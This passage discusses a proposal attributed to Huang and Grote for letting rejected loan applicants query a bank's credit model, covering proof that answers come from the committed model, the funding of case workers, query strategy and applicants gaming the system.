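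The provider could also answer from a different model. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this with fairly little computation, since each answer is a single output of the committed model. In this respect, recipient choice is easier to verify than a canonical rule.

Who pays the case workers also matters. An employee of the bank would know the model best but would have the same reasons as the bank to steer applicants away from awkward questions. An independent case worker would need time to learn each model. Huang and Grote suggest that experience with earlier cases would make later ones more efficient. That experience would also let an independent office notice when several applicants to one bank find the same problem.

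Even if the provider is honest, the applicant may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient whose doctor asks what might be causing her headaches. The patient knows her life better than anyone, but not which part of it is relevant. They mention that an applicant with only a few queries could ask about her most plausible suspicion first or spread the queries over different areas, such as demographic and financial features. The first approach is better for someone with a definite suspicion, and the second for someone like Aisha, who has no idea why the bank refused her. Aisha should check her records before trying either.

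Recipients can behave strategically too. A loan applicant could use all her queries to find the easiest way to qualify, even if the change wouldn't make her more likely to repay. People with money, education and good advisers will do this best, and Huang and Grote warn that it could deepen inequality over time. Free case workers would narrow the gap in advice, but wealthier people could still afford changes that others couldn't. An authority could discourage such gaming by reserving queries for complaints and refusing to search for thresholds, but a rejected applicant might reasonably want to know what to do next as well as whether the bank treated her fairly.
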